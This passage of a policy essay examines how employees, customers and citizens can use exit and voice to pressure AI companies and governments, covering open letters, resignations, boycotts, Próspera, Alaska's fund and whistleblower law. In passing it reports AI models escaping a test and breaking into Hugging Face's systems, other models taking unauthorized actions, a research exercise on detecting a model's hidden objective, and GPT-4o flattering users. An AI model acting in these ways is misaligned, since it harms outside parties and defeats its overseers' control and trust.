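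In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism and to let employees report risks anonymously to directors, regulators and outside experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after these channels failed, since whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were legal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

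The biggest letter so far drew much less resistance from employers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI said in a statement that it hoped to contribute to such an effort under the government's lead (reproduced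 in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

The executives could agree so easily because the letter committed them to nothing. Employees and managers were appealing together to the government, arguing that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. The argument is reasonable, but it gives every company an excuse not to slow down. Competition also limits what employees can achieve by pressuring one employer, because even a successful campaign might only change which company is ahead.

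Some employees have resigned instead. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, unusually, two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

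Days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace, and Altman agreed. Both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Coxon's resignation may have sped this up, but the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed both companies. They had paused some training over the summer, which Nolan attributes partly to employees' concerns. But OpenAI had still begun training a much more powerful model on August 28.

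When employees resign over safety, the ones who worry most tend to leave first, which is the same drawback Hirschman saw in schools and railways. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed about safety, and built one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Worried researchers then had somewhere else to work, but the added competition also gave OpenAI another reason to hurry.

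### What has happened since October 2026

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak and Balesni had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher they both worked with as part of their jobs. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

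Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the firings may discourage other employees, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

The same month, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's safety committees in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators and to set clear rules for working with them.

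The companies have partly kept that promise. Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to most of its systems, but not to the designs of its models. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, but METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

Employees have also continued to voice concerns. In November, more than two dozen sources described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. They feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it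 might hold back "even when it costs us". It is too early to tell whether either company will act on these statements of intent.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure on AI companies works because they fear losing staff and failing to recruit more. His example suggests it works only up to a point. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the commerce secretary could ask a court to halt dangerous training. After heavy criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the parts that overrode state laws, but Wiblin says it still hadn't offered to let states halt training themselves.

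### Is employees' leverage shrinking?

AI companies are automating their own employees' work faster than most other employers. Anthropic published its figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Google's figures come from Pichai's public statements.

| Company and measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80 percent in May 2026 |
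| Anthropic: AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1 percent in February 2026 | 26 percent in August 2026 |
| Google: new code that AI generated and engineers approved | Over 25 percent in October 2024 | 75 percent in April 2026 |

The companies report these figures themselves and define them differently, so the figures don't show which company has automated more. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads. Both companies sell AI tools to programmers, which gives them a reason to publish impressive numbers.

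None of the figures shows how much a company would lose if its employees left. Suppose ten engineers and an AI system produce 100 pieces of code a week. The AI writes 80 of them, and the engineers write 20 and check all 100. If five engineers quit and the rest can't check any faster, output falls to 50. If the AI can also check code, output falls only to 90. In both cases the company would report that AI writes 80 percent of its code, but the engineers' threat to leave is five times as strong in the first case.

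Companies still compete for the best researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that companies would rather negotiate with a dozen top researchers than lose them, and that employees should organize while this is true. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports employees who want to organize. Organized employees at two companies could also refuse to build the same dangerous system, so neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. This would address the main weakness of pressuring a single employer, but nobody has tried it, and Meta or a Chinese company could still build the system.

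The same essay warns that AI could begin to make these researchers obsolete as soon as next year. That is a guess, but ordinary engineers, who made up much of the protest over Maven, have probably already lost some leverage. Top researchers seem to be in a stronger position, at least as a group, but OpenAI fired three researchers despite their scarcity.

### What customers can do

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the model behind ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 of their posts. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. Users also objected to losing the choice of model, which many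 called a right.

These users behaved much like Hirschman's loyal members. They could have switched to a rival's app in minutes, but no rival offered GPT-4o, so they stayed and complained. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were all in English, so they may not represent the users who said nothing. OpenAI's concession was also temporary. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. By then it had little to lose by ignoring these users. Bringing the model back also may not have improved anything, since critics thought GPT-4o flattered its users and encouraged some of them to depend on it.

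Customers protested again at the end of February 2026, after OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon. According to Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, while Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. A legal expert Nolan interviewed thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to rule out some kinds of mass surveillance.

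A one-day jump in deletions is a poor measure of lost revenue, because people can delete an app and keep paying, or come back a week later. OpenAI's own employees were protesting at the same time, and at least one senior employee resigned, so its concessions can't be attributed to the boycott alone. But Google faced a staff protest without a comparable boycott and conceded nothing. This fits Belfield's view that companies are easier to pressure when they depend on the public's goodwill, although two cases can't establish it.

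Business customers have more revenue to withdraw. PitchBook (2026) put their share of Anthropic's revenue at 80 percent, with more than 1,000 of them paying over $1 million a year. Programmers can often choose another company's model from a menu, but a bank that has built its procedures around one model has to test everything again if it switches. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic needs to become so much a part of its clients' work that they could hardly switch. So far, these clients seem to complain mostly about cost, as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported. If they left over prices, Anthropic would have less money for safety work and no new reason to do it.

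The Pentagon has used exit more forcefully than any other customer, and it did so because Anthropic had limited how its models could be used. Customers punish a company for whatever they dislike about it, which may be its caution.

Switching helps when one company is visibly better on the issue that bothers the customer, as Anthropic was for people who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contract. It does little about faults that the companies share, just as it did little for passengers when the three coach companies all ran late. A customer who left OpenAI because its models had broken into Hugging Face would have found that Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions outside their tests. Customers also can't refuse to buy a model that a company uses only internally, and Mills reports that some insiders want to keep the most powerful models internal.

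### People who are harmed but are not customers

Canceling a subscription would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's models. Hugging Face discovered and contained the break-in itself, and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own tests. The publicity then helped bring about an outside investigation. Few victims would have the skill to trace such an attack or be well enough known to attract press coverage.

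Lawsuits can make a company pay people it has harmed, even if they buy nothing from it. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Neighbors of data centers have had less success. When Saline Township in Michigan voted against a huge data center for OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead.

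Lawsuits mostly compensate people for harm that has already happened, which would be no use against the kind of disaster Coxon and Hubinger fear. People who want to prevent one have to persuade politicians, and they depend on employees to tell them what the companies are building. After Mills's report in November, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Most of those employees had spoken anonymously.

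## What could keep exit and voice effective?

Proposals for keeping exit and voice effective would change how well people do if they leave, how much their departure hurts those in charge, how dangerous it is to speak, or whether people need leverage at all. A good whistleblower law, which makes speaking safer, might have let more of the worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI give their names, but it would do nothing for a clerk whose employer can replace her with software.

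### Making it easier to leave

Until November 2003, Americans who changed mobile phone companies lost their phone numbers. Regulators then required companies to let customers take their numbers with them. Minjung Park found in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) that prices fell by almost 7 percent on the plans with the most minutes, almost 5 percent on medium plans and about 1 percent on the smallest. Customers who never switched could benefit too, but the largest cuts went to those on the biggest plans, whom the companies most wanted to keep.

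People who leave a social network need a way to reach friends who stay, as well as their own data. Interoperability provides this by letting users of one service exchange messages with users of another. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires it of the largest messaging services, and in November 2025 WhatsApp began connecting its European users with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. This start is too small to show whether interoperability will lead WhatsApp to treat its users better.

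Other kinds of online exit are easy but put little pressure on anyone. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider 2020) points out that a user can leave a discussion group with one click and start another, usually on the same platform. The company keeps her as a user and may learn something useful to advertisers about her.

Open-weight models give AI users a more secure form of exit. Their developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If OpenAI had done this with GPT-4o, the people who protested its removal could have kept using it. The main objection is that nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Cheap models also help employers replace staff, so people can lose power as workers even if they gain it as customers.

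All these measures make leaving more attractive, but they don't make those in charge lose more when people go. In the earlier tax example, a citizen's threat to leave failed once AI could replace a third of her output, however good her alternative was. She also needs somewhere to go, and although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognizes everyone's right to leave any country, it doesn't oblige another country to let them settle.

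### Who gains from a new jurisdiction?

Some people want to create new places to move to. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, which poor countries would build on empty land under new rules guaranteed by a trusted foreign government. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, proposed in *The Network State* (2022) that online communities buy land in many places and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. No such community has become a recognized state. Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has gone further in practice than most projects of this kind.

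Honduras's Supreme Court struck down a first law on such zones in 2012. Congress then dismissed four of the judges who had voted against the law and passed a new one in 2013, according to Good Authority's *You want to live in a Freedom City?* (2025). The American company Honduras Próspera founded the zone in 2017. The zone has low taxes and private arbitration, and a medical company there can choose which country's regulations to follow or propose its own. By 2025 it had around 2,000 residents and "e-residents", many of whom had paid for the option to live there or register a business from abroad.

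Residents of Próspera ZEDE have some voice, but the founding company can block new rules. The zone's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws* requires six votes on a council of nine to pass a rule. The company picks four members, so the other five can't pass one on their own. Residents elect two members. Landowners elect another two, with a vote for every square meter they own, until the zone has more than 6,000 residents per square kilometer. On the 188 acres in the original application, that would take about 4,600 people. Residents can also repeal rules by referendum under certain conditions.

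A second Honduran zone, Ciudad Morazán, was meant for working-class families and has no elected body. A single owner rents out everything on three-month leases. Tenants can leave easily, but the owner can just as easily remove a troublesome tenant by not renewing her lease.

The people living next to Próspera had neither a vote in it nor an easy way to move. Crowell & Moring's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras* cites a report by the news site Rest of World that the village of Crawfish Rock lost its running water in 2019. Próspera connected the village to its own tank, but villagers called the prices unfair. They said the company later cut off the water when it heard they were trying to restore their old supply.

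Hondurans eventually revoked the zones through voice. Xiomara Castro promised to abolish them and won the presidency in November 2021, and Congress repealed the law the following April. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous about that but voted only eight to seven to make the ruling retroactive, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

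Honduras Próspera had prepared for a change of government. A 2021 agreement was supposed to preserve the company's legal terms for up to ten years after any repeal, according to *Honduras Próspera Inc. et al v. Republic of Honduras*, a decision by a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center. The zone's own chief official had signed the agreement, and Honduras denies that it binds the country. In December 2022 the company and its affiliates filed a claim for nearly $11 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual output. They now want $1.6 billion, according to Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026).

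Honduras left the arbitration center's convention in 2024, but a new president signed it again in March 2026. His government said this would restore legal security and attract investment, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). So a government that revokes a zone can still have reason to care about investors who might go elsewhere.

The zone's businesses still operate, but without the legal terms that attracted them. After the court's ruling, the zone's chief official, Jorge Colindres, asked residents to sign an addition to their contracts that would move some of the zone's powers into private agreements (*A letter from Próspera ZEDE's Technical Secretary Jorge Colindres*). In September 2026 the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing him and another man of treason. The company proposed talks the next day and promised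 to attract more than $1 billion if it reached an agreement to operate (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026).

Próspera mostly gave a new exit to people who already had several, such as foreign investors and patients who could pay for treatments unavailable at home. Some Hondurans gained too. The company's chief executive says the project generated about 3,500 jobs at its peak, according to La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*. But investors can ask an international tribunal for compensation, while a Honduran who loses a job at Próspera probably can't. A network state would face the same problem, since its land would lie in countries whose governments could change their minds.

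### Keeping those in charge dependent

Bell and Korinek recommend changing tax rules that make it cheaper to buy machines than to hire people. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of more than 25 percent, but equipment and software at about 5 percent after a 2017 reform. Suppose a company can hire a clerk or buy a program that does the same work, and each costs $50,000 before tax. With taxes of 28 and 5 percent, the clerk costs $64,000 and the program $52,500, so the company buys the program.

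Equal taxes would remove that incentive. But if the program's price fell to $10,000, it would take a special tax of $54,000 to make it as expensive as the clerk. Even then, she would have no leverage, because her employer could replace her with the program, pay the tax and be no worse off. Tax rules can slow automation while people and machines cost about the same. Once machines are much cheaper, tax rules can preserve wages more easily than bargaining power.

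The law could also keep a government dependent on people by requiring human police, soldiers and officials. Enough of them would have to be able to refuse an order, as some did in Leipzig and Seoul, because a few hand-picked operators approving automated decisions would hardly restrain a ruler. The usual objection, that a country with a human army might lose to one with an automated army, is serious for foreign wars but much weaker for policing, where a government doesn't face a rival army. A US Defense Department policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department wrote the policy and can change it.

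Broad share ownership would give people a different kind of leverage, because they could sell their shares or vote against the managers. Governments could also hold shares for everyone in a public fund, as Norway does with its oil wealth. Alaska has tried both a public fund and a form of private ownership.

In 1976, a year before oil began flowing through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature can't spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution again, but it can spend the earnings. Since 1982 it has used part of them to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the earnings on government, about 83 percent said no.

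The dividend had created a constituency, but its members could protect only part of the payment. After Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment to $1,022, a state senator sued him. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year, like other spending. Walker later abandoned his campaign for reelection, and Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising bigger payments. Yet legislators have not returned to the old formula. They paid $1,000 in 2025, when the formula would have produced more than $3,500.

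Alaskans had some power over the dividend, but many also wanted well-funded schools and no state income tax, and the state couldn't afford all three. Legislators could shrink the dividend but have not abolished it, and the state constitution has protected the fund's principal. A payment to everyone therefore seems to create enough support to survive in a democracy, but not enough to prevent cuts when money is short. In a dictatorship, recipients couldn't vote out leaders who cut the payment.

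Some Alaskans also own property that a governor can't take away with a veto. A 1971 federal law settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving them shares in new corporations, which received land and money. Shareholders elect the directors, receive any dividends and generally can't sell their shares. The restriction on selling may matter a great deal. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, but many sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry.

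Governments can take property too. In 2008, Argentina's government took over the private pension accounts of millions of workers. Two years later, Hungary's government told savers they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their private pension savings to the state, and about 97 percent complied. Both countries held competitive elections at the time. Taking shares is harder than cutting a dividend, but a government can easily find the shares if a few funds hold everyone's savings.

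Most proposals for broad ownership also start small. A 2025 American law gives each child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in shares. At a return of 7 percent a year, the account would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. A 3 percent annual withdrawal would then be about $100.

### Making it safer to speak

Encryption makes it harder for a government to read everyone's messages, so laws that protect it make organizing less dangerous. Police object that encryption also protects criminals. It often doesn't hide whom protesters contacted or where they were, which may be all the police need. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Conversations with AI have less protection than conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge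 in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot about his case were not privileged.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, cover employees of AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. The law protects them if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe, such as an accident that could kill more than 50 people. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may still have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal acts. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let employees report anonymously inside the company. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

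Protection alone may not persuade many people to speak. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often collect part of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent elsewhere. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Neither the California law nor the EU rules offer a reward. But rewards might attract false reports, and a regulator would still have to act on the true ones.

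Bell and Korinek also recommend unions and co-determination, in which employees help govern a company. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties. Employees separately elect works councils, which must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Deliveroo's Italian riders had no such power to approve or reject the company's scoring system before it was introduced.

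The evidence suggests that board seats give workers modest power. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that ended mandatory worker seats for some new firms. They found that worker representation did not raise wages, but companies that had it invested more. This answers the fear that workers on the board would drive investment away, but it doesn't show that they could stop a company from automating. German companies with fewer than 500 employees usually don't have to give workers any seats, so a company that automated enough jobs could escape the requirement.

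AI may also help people speak as a group. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI system draft statements that groups of British people with different views could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided. A similar system might help thousands of tenants or workers agree on their demands in an evening and then help them negotiate.

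But officials learn less from a million complaints if anyone can produce a persuasive one in seconds. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on a proposal to repeal its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. The marchers in Leipzig had learned from one another's presence partly because marching could lead to prison, which people seldom risk for something they don't care about.

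Frey and Schneider distinguish "affective" voice, such as debate, which tries to persuade those in charge, from "effective" voice, such as a vote, which binds them. Online platforms offer a great deal of affective voice and very little effective voice. Moderators of Reddit, a discussion site, had power only as long as the company thought it needed them. In 2015 moderators closed many of the site's forums in protest, and the chief executive resigned. When thousands of forums closed in 2023 over new fees, management kept the fees and threatened to replace moderators who would not reopen.

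Participatory budgeting, which Bell and Korinek recommend, gives residents a direct say over part of a city's spending. Sónia Gonçalves (2014) found that Brazilian cities that adopted it spent more on sanitation and health and had lower infant mortality. This is some of the better evidence that effective voice improves people's lives, although the cities chose to adopt it and may have differed from the others in other ways. Elected officials could usually end it, and Porto Alegre, where it began in 1989, suspended it in 2017.

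### Rules that don't rely on leverage

Constitutions and courts can protect people who have nothing to withhold, such as prisoners and small children. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a similar protection in which developers design AI agents to refuse orders that break important laws, so that the agents can't serve as "AI henchmen". A police drone might then refuse to arrest legislators without a legal basis, as some human officers would.

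A ruler who controls the legislature could change the law before giving the order, and whoever controls the training could still remove the safeguard or add a secret loyalty. Inspectors might find a secret loyalty, but only with enough access. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

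It is also unclear who would enforce any rule against a government that no longer needs the public. A court ruling may not be enough, since in Honduras in 2012 a ruling did not protect the judges who wrote it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast, 1997) explains obedience to constitutions as a coordination problem. Suppose a president needs the support of at least one of two groups to stay in power. If he abuses the first group and the second keeps supporting him, he survives. A constitution helps both groups agree on which acts they will resist together, which gives him a reason to avoid those acts. But if machines can replace the taxes and soldiers that the groups used to provide, he can survive without either group, however clearly he breaks the rules.

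The best reply is that early rules can determine who controls the machines. A country could forbid any one person to command all its automated police, require several independent bodies to approve changes to their software, and let courts and opposition parties inspect the software. It could also prevent any one company from owning most of the computing power. A president who broke the rules would then face rivals with machines of their own, even if ordinary people had lost their leverage. He would depend on those rivals much as earlier rulers depended on taxpayers and soldiers.

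Dispersed control would restrain a would-be dictator better than a written promise could, but it would mainly protect the people who hold a share of the power. The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 won real limits on royal power, but most of its protections for free men did not extend to serfs. The owners of a few AI companies might likewise stop a president from seizing their property but agree with him to ignore everyone else. Dispersed control would therefore work better when combined with honest elections and broad ownership.

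### Which measures can wait?

Some of these measures would be much harder to adopt after people had lost their leverage, because those in charge would have to give up an advantage voluntarily. The table assumes that AI eventually makes governments and companies much less dependent on people's work.

| Measure | Could it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Probably not | Its owners could later resist sharing it |
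| Human police, soldiers and officials | No | A ruler who already had obedient machines would have little reason to bring back people who could refuse |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders, with outside inspection | No | Whoever controlled an unrestricted system could block the change |
| Unions and co-determination | No | Workers can strike for these rights only while employers need them |
| Whistleblower protection | No | It is useful only while companies have human employees who can see the danger |
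| Equal taxes on people and machines | No | They make little difference once machines are far cheaper |
| Protection for private communication | Probably not | A government that already monitored everyone could stop people from organizing to demand it |
| Cash payments | Yes, if elections still work | Voters could demand them even if they had no jobs |
| Portable data and interoperable services | Yes, if governments still answer to users | They don't depend on users having jobs |
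| New jurisdictions | Yes, for people with money | A host government may want investors, but it has less reason to admit people whose work it doesn't need |
| AI that helps people organize | Yes | It remains useful if someone still has to answer them |

Several of the measures that could wait depend on elections that can still remove a government. Voters could also correct many of the other omissions if elections stayed honest, though possibly against the wishes of very rich owners. It might be impossible to introduce the delayed measures if elections failed before they were adopted.

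Acting early is also risky, because legislators may entrench a rule before they understand the technology. A requirement to use human soldiers might prove dangerous in a war, and a public fund might buy shares in the wrong companies. Alaskans handled this risk fairly well in 1976. Before most of the money arrived, they made it hard for the legislature to spend the Alaska Permanent Fund's principal, but they let later generations decide how to spend the earnings.
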